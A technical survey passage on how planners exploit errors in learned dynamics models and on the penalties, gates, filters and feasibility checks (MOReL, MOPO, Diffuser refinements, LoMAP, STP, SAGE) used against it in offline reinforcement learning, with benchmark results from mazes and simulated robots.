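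Boney and colleagues also tested the penalty on half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six joints. They trained three sets of dynamics models and ran each for five episodes with different planners. CEM reached an average return of 10,955 without the penalty and 12,967 with it, although the standard deviations were around 3,000. Gradient search failed completely without the penalty and reached 12,796 with it. On a cart that balances a pole, with only one action to choose at each step, the planners did not exploit the model and the penalty made no noticeable difference.

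### Disagreement among several models

A year later, two groups used ensembles to find where a learned model is unreliable. Each ensemble was a set of dynamics models trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Their predictions tend to be similar where there is plenty of data and to differ where the models have to extrapolate.

Both groups trained a policy, a rule that chooses an action in each state, instead of ranking a batch of plans. The policies were trained on trajectories generated by the learned models. Both groups had only a fixed set of recordings to learn from, a setting called offline reinforcement learning. Policy training also searches for high predicted returns, so it can exploit model errors much as a planner does.

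Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, measure the largest disagreement between any two models $f_i$ and $f_j$ in the ensemble:

$$\mathrm{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j} \| f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a) \|_2$$

If this exceeds a threshold, the next state is an artificial state called HALT, which the trajectory can never leave. The modified rule for the next state and the reward is

$$s' = \begin{cases} \text{HALT} & \text{if } \mathrm{disc}(s,a) > \text{threshold or } s = \text{HALT} \\ \text{a sample from } \hat P(\cdot \mid s,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
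\qquad
r_p(s,a) = \begin{cases} -\kappa & \text{if } s = \text{HALT} \\ r(s,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\hat P$ is the learned dynamics. If $\kappa$ is the size of the largest possible reward, HALT is at least as bad as anything that could really follow.

This checks each transition and discards everything the model predicts after an unfamiliar one. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls it truncation. A trajectory still keeps the rewards it collected before HALT, so a planner could choose it if the unfamiliar step came late enough. The planner in *Model-Based Offline Planning with Trajectory Pruning* (Zhan, Zhu and Xu, 2021) applies the check to whole candidates. It removes any trajectory whose disagreement reaches the threshold at even one step, then optimises over the refined set.

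Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, use a penalty instead:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda \max_i \| \Sigma_i(s,a) \|_F$$

Here $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, and the subtracted term is the largest spread that any model in the ensemble predicts for its own output. They argue that a penalty allows a policy to take a few risky actions and return to familiar states, whereas HALT would end the trajectory. Unlike disagreement between models, their uncertainty measure can remain large where the real system is noisy, even if the models have ample data there.

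Disagreement between models doesn't reliably show whether their predictions are wrong. Suppose four models predict the next position of the point mass from the first section as 0.70, 0.73, 0.77 and 0.80 m. Their disagreement is 0.10 m, so a threshold of 0.05 m rejects the transition, although their average of 0.75 m may be exactly right. If all four wrongly predict 1.5 m, the disagreement is zero and the transition passes. Kidambi and colleagues acknowledge the first kind of mistake. Their definition counts a state-action pair as known only if the model's accuracy there can be guaranteed, so it may label a pair unknown even though the model predicts it accurately.

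Both methods come with a proof that the modified return is, at least approximately, a lower bound on the real return. The proofs assume a reliable bound on the model's error. Yu and colleagues say their practical measure has no such guarantee, and Kidambi and colleagues leave the disagreement threshold to be tuned.

On simulated walking and running robots, MOReL had the best average result on 12 of 20 datasets, while the next-best method led on five. Training on the learned model without a safeguard did about as well as earlier methods at first, but its real performance could fall quickly after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement. With HALT, performance rose almost steadily.

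Kidambi and colleagues also compared the two methods on 12 datasets from D4RL, a standard benchmark on which 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert. MOReL averaged 64 and MOPO 37. MOReL scored higher on all eight datasets for the hopper and the walker, and MOPO scored higher on all four for half-cheetah. The methods also differ in their uncertainty measure and training algorithm, so these results don't show whether a gate is better than a penalty.

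A penalty can also lower performance. On hopper data that included expert behaviour, MOPO scored 24, compared with 56 for the same kind of training without the penalty and 112 for imitating the data. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) likewise notes that MOPO often fails to recover expert performance present in its data. The approach is still used, for instance in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), which adapts the penalty to a world model for real robots.

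### Discarding unreliable rollouts

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, use disagreement to discard predicted trajectories before they reach the policy. Their agent has a latent world model and five small networks that predict the encoding of the next observation. The uncertainty $u_t$ of a step is the variance of these five predictions. The filter flags a step if

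$$u_t > \mu_t + 2\sigma_t$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are running averages of the mean and standard deviation of uncertainty at that depth of the rollout. It discards a rollout if it has flagged at least a quarter of the steps. Separate averages for each depth matter because uncertainty normally grows as a prediction reaches further ahead. A single threshold for all depths gave worse results.

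On a highway task in the driving simulator CARLA, the agent earned a reward of 476, against 375 for DreamerV3, which it builds on. It also drove further (502 m against 391 m), and its crash intensity was higher roughly in proportion to the distance (3,064 against 2,449). Some of the improvement comes from a second use of the same signal, a bonus for exploring where the networks disagree. In an ablation, the filter and the bonus each helped on their own, and the combination worked best.

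The filter's settings suit policy training better than a final check on a candidate plan. A single step through a wall makes a plan infeasible, but the filter allows isolated uncertain steps. Its threshold is also relative to running averages, which rise if the world model becomes less reliable everywhere. The filter then accepts rollouts it would previously have discarded. A few bad rollouts among many may do little damage in training, but a planner might execute a bad one that the filter accepted.

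### Familiarity is not feasibility

Like the resemblance checks in the first section, the denoising penalty and the ensemble methods can penalise or reject a feasible plan because it is unlike the recorded data.

Boney and colleagues saw the drawback of this when they trained agents from scratch, alternating between planning and collecting new data. Half-cheetah learned to run within a few episodes, but its performance stopped improving after about ten and never matched what the comparison method achieved after 300. The penalty discouraged the agent from trying unfamiliar movements that would have supplied better data. Adding random noise to its actions improved the final results considerably.

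Kidambi and colleagues' theory gives a bound on this cost. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, MOReL's policy falls short of the best possible policy by at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb E\big[\gamma^{T}\big]$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $T$ the number of steps before the best policy first enters an unknown region. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $\gamma^T$ is 0.90 if this happens after ten steps and below 0.01 if it happens after 500. Kidambi and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, no method that learns only from the recordings can do much better. The recordings alone don't reveal which unfamiliar plans would work. Outside knowledge can, such as the acceleration limit of the point mass, which applies equally to manoeuvres that nobody has tried.

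How much novelty a check permits depends on what it compares. The reactor plan raised production faster than the control scheme that generated the data, even though the penalty favoured familiar behaviour. The autoencoder's input covered only half an hour at a time, so a plan could join familiar pieces in a new order. For the same reason, the check would miss a problem that appears only over several hours.

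A penalty can also allow new behaviour if the model generalises well. Yu and colleagues trained a policy to jump while running, using recordings of half-cheetah learning to run. MOPO's policy scored 4,017, compared with 2,971 for training without the penalty and 1,809 for the best recorded trajectory. In a similar test, a four-legged robot trained to run straight ahead had to run at a 30-degree angle. MOPO scored 2,531 and training without the penalty scored only 14, so the penalty kept the policy from exploiting the model without confining it to recorded behaviour.

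### Retraining the model on the planner's own mistakes

Another response is to make the model accurate on the plans the planner tends to select. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of doing this with DINO-WM, a latent world model that uses a fixed, pretrained image encoder. Such a model learns to predict the next state from recorded trajectories, but gradient search then applies it to action sequences unlike any in the recordings.

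Their first method, online world modelling, repeats four steps:

1. It takes the start and end of a recorded trajectory as a start and a goal.
2. It searches by gradient for actions that reach the goal according to the model.
3. It executes these actions in a simulator and encodes the images that result.
4. It adds the corrected trajectory to the training data and trains the model further.

Only the third step needs the simulator.

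Their second method, adversarial world modelling, needs no simulator because it uses only the recordings. It looks for small changes to the recorded latent state and action that increase the prediction error most, and trains the model to predict the recorded next state anyway:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb E\Big[ \max_{\delta_a,\, \delta_z} \big\| f_\theta(z_t + \delta_z,\, a_t + \delta_a) - z_{t+1} \big\|_2^2 \Big]$$

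Here $f_\theta$ is the world model, and the changes $\delta_a$ and $\delta_z$ must stay within fixed limits. The method approximates the inner maximum with a single gradient step.

The recorded next state isn't quite correct for a changed action. For the point mass, raising the acceleration by 0.1 m/s² changes the next speed by 0.05 m/s, but the training target stays the same. The method therefore smooths the model's predictions without adding information about what untried actions do. The smoothing removes many of the local minima in which gradient search gets stuck. If the changes to the latent state are too large, planning gets worse.

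The table gives the results with replanning, over 50 trials per task. The first four rows are success rates in percent. The last two are scores from 0 to 100 for how closely a pile of particles or a rope matches its goal shape.

| Task | Original model, gradient search | After online training | After adversarial training | Original model, CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT (push a T-shaped block) | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
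| PointMaze (steer a ball through a maze) | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall (reach the next room through a door) | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher (move a two-joint arm to a target) | 42 | not tested | 76 | 66 |
| Granular (push particles into shape) | 74 | not tested | 79 | 80 |
| Rope (push a rope into shape) | 18 | not tested | 39 | 39 |

Adversarial training let gradient search roughly match or beat CEM on every task. Some of the leads are small, such as three trials out of 50 on PointMaze. The more practical gain is speed, since gradient search took less than a tenth of CEM's time on PushT.

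Online training helped on only one of the paper's three tasks, but the first version, from December 2025, presented both methods as ways to close the gap between the model's accuracy in training and in planning. A later revision reports the same success rates for online training but concludes that it does not reduce the gap between the model's predictions and the simulator. This is evidence against the idea that training a model on the outcomes of the planner's bad plans stops the planner from exploiting it.

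Parthasarathy and colleagues go further and conclude that more data and computation alone won't make gradient search viable, but their experiment is too small to establish that. Online training made only one pass over 500 to 6,000 new trajectories, depending on the task.

Retraining for one planner can also affect another. In the first version's tests on Wall, adversarial training raised CEM's success rate from 82% to 94% with replanning, but lowered it from 74% to 30% when CEM had to execute its whole plan without replanning.

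## Maze plans that pass through walls

The methods in the last section tried to stop a search from exploiting a learned dynamics model. Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, largely removed the separate search. They observed that powerful optimisers exploit learned models and often return plans that look like adversarial examples. Their planner, Diffuser, learns to generate whole trajectories from recordings, so planning is almost the same as sampling. Diffuser still sometimes draws a path through a wall, even though samples that resemble recorded behaviour should offer few opportunities for exploitation.

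This error is easy to detect in mazes because the map shows whether a path crosses a wall. Most of the experiments below use Maze2D, a group of D4RL benchmark tasks. An agent has to reach a goal in a U-shaped, medium or large maze within 300, 600 or 800 steps respectively, and earns a reward only at the goal. The recordings show a controller travelling between random locations. As elsewhere in D4RL, 100 is the expert's score.

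### Planning as sampling

Diffuser represents a plan as a table with one column per time step, which holds the state and the action. It fills the table with random numbers and removes noise from all columns together. To plan a route, it writes the current state into the first column and the goal into the last one after every denoising step. The network fills in the rest, much as an image model completes a picture with a missing part. If the task has rewards instead of a fixed goal, a second network predicts the return of the partly denoised plan, and the planner shifts the plan along the gradient of that prediction. In both cases it samples, approximately, from

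$$\tilde p(\tau) \propto p_\theta(\tau)\, h(\tau)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the learned distribution of trajectories and $h$ expresses the goal or the reward. The walls enter only through $p_\theta$, which may make a path through a wall unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

In a single denoising step, Diffuser predicts each part of the plan using only nearby time steps. Repeating this denoising many times makes the whole plan coherent. Diffuser can therefore join familiar pieces in new ways. After training only on straight trajectories, it generated V-shaped ones by switching from one line to another where they crossed.

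Janner and colleagues reported that Diffuser scored 113.9 in the U-shaped maze, 121.5 in the medium one and 123.0 in the large one, although the agent followed each plan without replanning. MPPI, the sampling method from the first section, scored 33.2, 10.2 and 5.1 with the true dynamics. Its predictions were accurate, but it makes candidates by randomly varying an action sequence, and these rarely reach the goal in a maze that takes hundreds of steps to cross. On simulated walking and running tasks, Janner and colleagues also tried Diffuser as the dynamics model inside optimisers such as MPPI. That combination did no better than random, so Diffuser's advantage seems to come from the plans it proposes rather than from more accurate prediction.

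### How a sampled path ends up in a wall

Suppose that a block stands in the middle of a room. Half of the recorded routes pass it one metre to the left of its centre, at −1, and half pass it one metre to the right, at +1. If we describe a route by this one number and add normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best denoiser turns a noisy value $x$ into

$$\tanh(x / \sigma^2)$$

With $\sigma = 3$, the denoiser moves a value of 1 to 0.11, close to the centre of the block. This is a sensible average while there is too much noise to tell which side the route takes. As the noise falls, the denoiser has to move values towards one side or the other, so its curve becomes steep. With $\sigma = 0.3$, it moves a value of 0.1 to 0.80, and its slope at the centre is 11. A network that learns a flatter curve leaves some samples between the two routes, inside the block.

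Diffuser is useful because it generates routes that are not in its recordings. Its training loss measures how well the network predicts the noise added to recorded trajectories, so the loss does not distinguish a new path through an empty corridor from a new path through a wall. A perfect fit to the recordings would prevent plans that pass through walls, but the planner would then return only recorded routes.

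### Restoring a noisy plan

Lee, Kim and Choi (2023), in *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis*, used the diffusion model itself to look for infeasible plans. They add noise to a finished plan, let the model remove it again, and measure how far the plan has moved. The average over several draws of noise is the restoration gap:

$$\text{gap}(\tau) = \mathbb E_{\epsilon}\, \big\| \tau - \text{restore}(\tau + \sigma \epsilon) \big\|_2$$

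Here $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise, $\sigma$ sets its size, and "restore" runs the denoising process from that noise level back to zero. The model should be able to rebuild a feasible plan from familiar pieces, but it should turn an impossible plan into a different one. The reactor experiment in the last section used a similar signal, the distance a denoiser moved a short window of measurements. The restoration gap differs in that it is measured over the whole plan, after adding noise.

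How well the gap separates feasible from infeasible plans depends on the noise level. In the example with the block, with a perfect model and $\sigma = 0.5$, a route at +1 has an average gap of 0.07. A plan through the centre has a gap of 1 because it always comes back on one side or the other. With $\sigma = 3$, the feasible route comes back on the wrong side about 45% of the time, which raises its average gap to 0.90, close to that of the infeasible plan. Lee and colleagues nevertheless got the best results at a noise level of 0.9, on a scale where 1 leaves only noise. At that level, the gap probably depends partly on how typical a plan is of the model's output, so a feasible but unusual detour could also have a large gap.

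In the large maze, plans that crossed walls had larger gaps than normal plans, and plans with large gaps performed worse. Lee and colleagues also prove that a suitable threshold rarely misses infeasible plans or rejects feasible ones. However, the proof assumes most of what a detector would have to establish, because it requires the model's estimated gradient of the log-density to be larger in magnitude for every infeasible plan than for any feasible one, by a sufficient margin. Lee and colleagues compared the gap with known violations only in Maze2D, where the map shows which plans are infeasible.

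Every gap requires several denoising runs, so they trained a network $\mathcal G$ to predict it directly from a partly denoised plan. They then steered the generation of plans in the direction

$$\nabla \mathcal J - \beta\, \nabla \mathcal G$$

where $\mathcal J$ is the predicted return and $\beta$ a weight. This pushes plans towards high returns and small predicted gaps, but it also gives the planner a second learned function to exploit. With a larger planning budget, performance fell because the guidance produced adversarial plans that looked good to the gap predictor.

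Their remedy penalises abrupt changes along an attribution map, which shows how much each transition in the plan contributes to the predicted gap. They assume that a large gap normally comes from a sequence of transitions, so a single extreme contribution is suspect. That assumption doesn't obviously suit mazes, where a real wall crossing can be a single transition, but the penalty still helped in the large maze. The score there rose from 123.5 for plain Diffuser to 135.4 with the gap predictor and 143.9 with the extra penalty. A discriminator, a network trained to tell recorded plans from generated ones, raised it only to 127.0 when used in the same way.

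The full method added less than one point in the U-shaped maze (108.6 to 109.5) and about two in the medium one (129.8 to 132.1). These gains are smaller than the differences between separate runs of plain Diffuser, which Janner and colleagues had measured at 113.9 and 121.5 in the same two mazes.

The restoration gap also applies to a task where a robot arm stacks blocks. Plans with large gaps showed the arm jumping to a new position or grasping a block from underneath others. Guidance raised the score from 53.3 to 65.3, where 100 is a perfect stack. But guidance changes plans while the model generates them and doesn't filter the finished batch, so a plan that still crosses a wall goes on to the evaluator.

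### Pulling samples towards recorded routes

Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, avoid the learned gap predictor. Their method, LoMAP, corrects the partly denoised plan with the recordings themselves:

1. It estimates what the plan will look like without noise.
2. It finds the recorded trajectories most similar to that estimate. Lee and Choi tried 5, 10 and 20 of them.
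3. It adds noise to these trajectories until they are as noisy as the current plan.
4. It computes the main directions in which they vary, keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance.
5. It projects the current plan onto the space that these directions span.

The planner then continues with the next denoising step. LoMAP needs no training and works best in the middle and later stages of denoising.

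Lee and Choi tested this by drawing random start-goal pairs in the large maze and sampling 10, 20 or 30 plans for each pair. The table shows the share of pairs with at least one plan that crossed a wall.

| Plans per pair | Diffuser | Diffuser, pushed away from walls by a gradient | Diffuser with LoMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 49% | 35% |
| 20 | 62% | 54% | 35% |
| 30 | 66% | 61% | 38% |

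These figures show something about how the errors are distributed, though not what proportion of plans are infeasible. If every Diffuser plan had the same independent chance of crossing a wall, 50% at ten plans would imply about 88% at 30. The measured figure was 66%, so the crossings are concentrated in certain pairs of start and goal. The share barely rises with LoMAP, which seems to cross walls repeatedly for about a third of the pairs and almost never for the rest. Drawing more candidates for one of the difficult pairs may therefore add more plans that cross walls.

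The method in the middle column represents the walls as a set of spheres and pushes each planned position out of any sphere it enters. It did little better than plain Diffuser, even though it used a map of the walls. Lee and Choi suggest that gradients work poorly with nonconvex constraints, which here means that the free space bends around obstacles. For instance, when a path crosses a wall, the gradient may push one position back to the near side and the next one forward to the far side. Neither position is then inside the wall, but the path still crosses it. A gate that tested the whole path against the same map would have removed it.

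LoMAP's projection can also fail to move a path out of an obstacle. In the example with the block, the recorded routes at −1 and +1 span a line that includes 0, so projecting onto that line leaves a path through the block unchanged. The method works if the nearest recordings all pass on the same side. Lee and Choi acknowledge that LoMAP keeps plans close to the recordings, which may restrict new behaviour, and that their similarity measure may work poorly for high-dimensional observations such as images.

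They blame infeasible plans mainly on inaccurate return guidance. A network trained with squared error predicts the average return that a noisy plan might lead to, while exact guidance requires the logarithm of the average exponential of the return:

$$\mathbb E\big[\mathcal J(\tau^0) \mid \tau^i\big] \;\le\; \log \mathbb E\big[e^{\mathcal J(\tau^0)} \mid \tau^i\big]$$

Here $\tau^i$ is the noisy plan and $\tau^0$ is the finished one. If a noisy plan is equally likely to end with a return of 0 or 4, the left side is 2 and the right side is 3.3. The planner follows the gradient of the left side, which generally points in a different direction from the gradient of the right side. This could explain errors in tasks with return guidance, but not the wall crossings in Maze2D, where Diffuser fixes the start and goal and uses no return gradient. Imperfect denoising is a more likely cause there.

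LoMAP raised the score in the large maze to 151.9, from the 123.0 that Janner and colleagues had reported for Diffuser. On nine datasets of simulated walking and running, it also lowered the squared transition error, which Lee and Choi measured with the true dynamics, by about 8% to 39%. The plans became more consistent with the dynamics but were still not exactly feasible. In Maze2D, more than a third of the batches of 30 still contained a path through a wall, which an evaluator could pick if it favours such paths.

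### A penalty based on the map

*Shortcut Trajectory Planning for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Tsuruoka, 2026) adds a check at this last stage, when the planner chooses among finished candidates. Its planner, STP, uses a shortcut model, which is similar to a diffusion model but trained to take large denoising steps. STP generates a maze plan in three steps, whereas Diffuser often needs dozens or hundreds.

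An STP plan for a maze is a list of 32 states, including the current one. Consecutive states are 15 time steps apart, so the plan extends 465 steps ahead. The planner generates 30 such lists and picks one. An inverse-dynamics model then infers the next action from the current state and the planned state 15 steps later. The agent executes that action, and the planner starts again.

The critic that ranks the candidates learned from recorded trajectories $\tau$ and the discounted returns $R$ that followed them, by minimising

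$$\mathbb E_{\tau \sim \mathcal D}\big[ (V(\tau) - R)^2 \big]$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the set of recordings and $V$ the critic's score. As Wang and Tsuruoka point out, such a critic can give impossible plans "spuriously high" scores.

In a maze, a critic's errors on infeasible plans are likely to favor paths through walls, because these paths are often shortcuts and discounting favors early arrival. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward after 200 steps counts for 0.13 and the same reward after 150 steps for 0.22. A critic that has correctly learned to prefer short routes among feasible plans may therefore apply the same preference to an infeasible one and choose the path through the wall.

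STP corrects the score with a penalty $\Psi$ for overlap between the plan and the blocked cells of the maze, and selects

$$c^* = \arg\max_{c \in \{1,\dots,30\}} \Big[ V(\tau^{(c)}) - \lambda\, \Psi(\tau^{(c)}) \Big]$$

with $\lambda = 5$. Wang and Tsuruoka give no formula for $\Psi$, so it isn't clear how large a lead in the critic's score the penalty can offset.

To measure the effect, they ran the planner with and without the penalty, keeping the trained networks and all other settings the same.

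| Maze | Critic alone | Critic minus penalty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 158.5 ± 2.3 | 159.3 ± 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Medium | 175.4 ± 1.6 | 176.9 ± 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Large | 181.9 ± 4.7 | 215.1 ± 2.9 | 33.2 |

The first two differences are smaller than the margins of error and could be due to chance. The third is about six times the combined margin, so it is unlikely to be random variation between episodes. But the comparison used the same trained networks throughout, so it doesn't show how much the gain would vary with a newly trained critic or generator.

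Wang and Tsuruoka explain the pattern by how often candidates cross walls. In a simple maze few do, so the critic alone usually picks a feasible one, while a larger maze has more walls to cross. This explanation is plausible but unmeasured, since they don't report how many candidates or winners overlapped a wall in each maze. Lee and Choi's counts support it for a different planner, Diffuser, which produced more wall crossings in the large maze than in the medium one. The gains from the restoration gap followed the same pattern.

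The consequences of a wrong choice may also matter. In a large maze, two neighbouring corridors can be far apart by any real route. The critic then gives a bigger advantage to plans that cross the wall between them, and the agent loses more time when it heads for that wall. The penalty could therefore help more in the large maze even if violations were equally common in all three mazes.

Without the penalty, the agent could still reach the goal. In Wang and Tsuruoka's example, it took a longer, winding path and bumped into walls or slid along them. It replanned after every action, so it never had to follow an impossible plan to the end. The 33-point difference may therefore largely reflect lost time, and it doesn't mean that the penalty turned failures into successes. For a real robot, hitting walls could matter more than the delay, but the benchmark doesn't count collisions, so the experiment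 doesn't measure how many the penalty prevented.

The penalty can also improve later batches. After the first step, STP starts denoising from a mix of 30% previous plan and 70% noise instead of pure noise. A path through a wall that wins one round can therefore influence the candidates in the next, much as bad elites influence CEM. STP applies the penalty before it chooses the plan to reuse, so the penalty can keep such a path from being reused. Without reuse, the scores fell to 119.4, 145.7 and 187.2, so in the two smaller mazes reuse contributed far more than the penalty did.

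The benefit of the penalty probably also depends on the planner's generator. Consistency Trajectory Planning, the earlier planner that STP builds on, scored 216.7 in the large maze with 50 candidates, about the same as STP with the penalty. If it ranked candidates by the critic alone, as the description of STP suggests, its generator may have proposed fewer paths through walls, or its critic may have overrated such paths less.

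### What the map doesn't show

The penalty requires a map that marks every blocked cell. Maze2D provides one, but a robot in an unfamiliar building would have to build its own, and the check would miss any obstacle not on that map. The restoration gap and LoMAP need only recordings. They can also respond to errors that a map wouldn't show, such as a plan in which a robot arm jumps from one position to another.

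Even with a perfect map, the check tests only where the planned states are, not whether any actions connect them. If $\Psi$ checks only the states, it can also miss a wall between two states 15 time steps apart. Checking the straight line between them would catch the wall, but could reject a feasible turn around a corner.

A plan can also fail without touching a wall, for example if the next state is farther down an empty corridor than the agent can travel in 15 steps. The penalty is then zero, so detecting the error requires a test of the transitions, such as the learned one that Lu and colleagues applied in the same family of mazes.

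Checking the whole path does have an advantage over checking only its first few steps. Suppose a plan follows a corridor to a dead end and then passes through the wall. The early transitions are all feasible, so a check limited to them would let the agent enter the corridor. Checking the whole path against the map detects the wall crossing before the agent moves.

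## Learned checks for transitions and dead ends

Lu and colleagues call their learned test of transitions SAGE, short for Self-supervised Action Gating with Energies. (The planning paper *SAGE* (2026) uses the same acronym for a different method, Subgoal-Conditioned Action Generation.)

SAGE doesn't generate plans or estimate their value. It leaves both to an existing planner and changes only which candidate wins.

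### The planner underneath

That planner is Diffusion Veteran (DV). In *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, Haofei Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) trained over 6,000 diffusion models to find out which design choices matter, and built DV from the best ones. (Yuan Lu is the first author of the SAGE paper.) DV generates 50 sequences of states without steering them towards high returns. A critic trained on recorded trajectories picks one, and an inverse-dynamics model infers the action that should lead to the next planned state.

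They compared this with two common ways of steering the generator. Classifier guidance uses the gradient of the return, as Diffuser does. Classifier-free guidance trains the diffusion model with the return as an extra input, then sets that input to a high value when generating plans. The table gives D4RL scores for each method, using the best time spacing tried between planned states.

| Tasks | Unguided, no selection | Classifier guidance | Classifier-free guidance | Best of 50 unguided plans |
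|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D | 59 | 127 | 94 | 164 |
| AntMaze (a four-legged robot in a maze) | 68 | 71 | 57 | 83 |
| Kitchen (a robot arm doing several household tasks) | 65 | 62 | 89 | 84 |

Selecting among unguided plans worked best in both kinds of maze. In Kitchen, where most recordings are far from optimal, classifier-free guidance worked better. Lu and colleagues (2025) therefore suggest that unguided sampling works well when the data contain enough near-optimal behaviour.

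Selecting plans with the critic raised the Maze2D score from 59 to 164, so most of its rankings must be sound. A feasibility check for this planner has to correct the critic's occasional mistakes without rejecting the plans it rightly ranks highly.

### Learning what one step looks like

SAGE learns in two stages from recorded states and actions, without rewards. The first stage trains an encoder that turns each state, which has between 4 and 60 numbers depending on the task, into a latent vector of 256 numbers. The encoder is part of a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), so it learns by predicting encodings of future states instead of the states themselves.

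During training, the encoder receives 16 consecutive states with 30% of the numbers and 10% of the time steps blanked out. A second network uses the resulting vectors to predict the encodings of states one to five steps later. A slowly updated copy of the encoder computes the target encodings from the complete future states.

An encoder could satisfy this objective by giving every state the same vector. Every prediction would then be perfect, and a check built on the encoder would find no error in any transition. SAGE prevents this by adding two terms to the objective. One penalises any latent dimension whose standard deviation across a batch falls below 1, and the other penalises correlations between dimensions.

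The second stage freezes the encoder and trains a predictor $f_\eta$, which takes a latent state and an action and returns the next latent state. Its loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal L = \sum_{j=1}^{W} \| \hat z_{t+j} - z_{t+j} \|_1 \;+\; \| \hat z^{\,\text{roll}}_{t+4} - z_{t+4} \|_1 \;+\; \max(0,\; m - E_{\text{neg}})$$

The first part measures one-step errors over a window of $W$ steps, starting each prediction from the recorded state. In the second part, the predictor runs for four steps on its own output. The third part keeps the predictor from ignoring the actions.

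A predictor can often predict the next state from the present one without using the actions. A runner in mid-stride, for example, will usually continue the stride. A predictor that ignored the actions would have low errors on recordings but couldn't detect an action that doesn't fit. Lu and colleagues therefore give the predictor actions from a different recording and measure its error, $E_{\text{neg}}$. If this error is below a margin $m$ of 0.10, the loss increases by the difference, so an error of 0.04 adds 0.06.

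They found that this term was above zero only in the first ten of 200,000 training steps. It is also a weak safeguard, because it only requires the predictor to have a large error when given wrong actions, and a predictor that is inaccurate with every action meets that requirement.

### From transition error to a choice

DV's plans contain only states, so the inverse-dynamics model fills in the actions for the first $K = 10$ steps. A plan's energy $E$ is the latent transition error from the first section, averaged over those steps. SAGE keeps the 80% of candidates with the lowest energy, or 40 from a pool of 50, and picks the one with the highest $J - \lambda E$, where $\lambda = 0.1$. A plan whose energy is 0.5 higher than another's therefore needs a score $J$ more than 0.05 higher to be chosen over it. Lu and colleagues used these settings for every task and chose them without running the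 planner on the benchmark. They set $K$ with tests on corrupted recordings and $\lambda$ by comparing the typical sizes of $J$ and $E$.

In the point-mass example, no single acceleration could produce both the position and the speed in candidate B. If the inverse-dynamics model returns 2 m/s², the predictor places the mass at 0.75 m instead of the planned 1.5 m, and the mismatch raises the energy. Candidate C, which needs 8 m/s², can still get an energy of zero if the model returns that acceleration. A model trained on recorded actions should rarely return it, but limiting actions to their permitted range before computing the energy would be safer.

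Filling in the actions this way is useful because the machine will execute the inferred action, so the energy evaluates the step it would attempt. If the inverse-dynamics model infers a poor action between two planned states, the plan should get a high energy, even if another action would connect them.

The average hides how the errors are distributed. A plan with one impossible step (an error of 1) and nine perfect steps has an energy of 0.1, the same as a plan with ten slightly inaccurate steps (errors of 0.1 each). Using the largest error instead would separate these two plans, but then a single bad prediction could get a good plan rejected.

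### How well the energy detects impossible steps

Lu and colleagues first tested the energy on recordings they had corrupted. They shuffled the actions within a short interval and left the states unchanged, so every action was realistic but most no longer matched the movement. The energy rose sharply inside the interval. Its AUROC for detecting the corrupted steps was 0.98 for simulated walking and running, 0.98 for Kitchen, 0.99 for Maze2D and 0.94 for AntMaze.

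A second test compared the energy with simpler predictors on single transitions, half of which had actions from other recordings. The simpler predictors included a linear model of the state and an ordinary neural network trained on the state for as long as SAGE's predictor. The table gives the AUROC of each.

| Tasks | Linear model | Ordinary network | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
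| Maze2D | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Kitchen | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| AntMaze | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

For a point moving in a maze, the linear model detects wrong actions nearly as well as SAGE does. The learned latent space helps most in Kitchen, where each state consists of 60 numbers. The ordinary network did worse there than the linear model, so it may have been poorly suited to the task, which may explain some of SAGE's lead over it.

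Both tests are probably easier than detecting infeasible generated plans, because they pair real states with randomly chosen wrong actions. In an infeasible plan, the generator produces the states and the inverse-dynamics model supplies the actions that best fit them, so the mismatch may be smaller. Lu and colleagues don't report an AUROC for generated plans, although they could have used the Maze2D map to identify which ones cross walls.

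The test of SAGE on generated plans is visual, and uses the maze stress test with 500 candidates mentioned in the second section. In a sample of 100 trajectories, the critic alone selected some that passed through walls or left the maze. With SAGE, the selected plans kept to the corridors and still took varied routes. Without counts, we can't tell how many wall crossings remained, or how many the same check would have prevented in a pool of 50 candidates.

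### Benchmark scores

The main comparison covers 18 D4RL tasks with 500 episodes each. DV and SAGE share the same generator and critic.

| Tasks | DV | DV with SAGE | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running (9 tasks) | 82.9 | 84.4 | 1.6 (1.2 to 2.0) |
| Kitchen (2) | 81.8 | 85.6 | 3.8 (3.2 to 4.3) |
| AntMaze (4) | 81.6 | 84.5 | 2.9 (0.5 to 5.3) |
| Maze2D (3) | 161.6 | 163.1 | 1.5 (−0.5 to 3.5) |
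| All 18 | 95.59 | 97.69 | 2.10 (1.42 to 2.78) |

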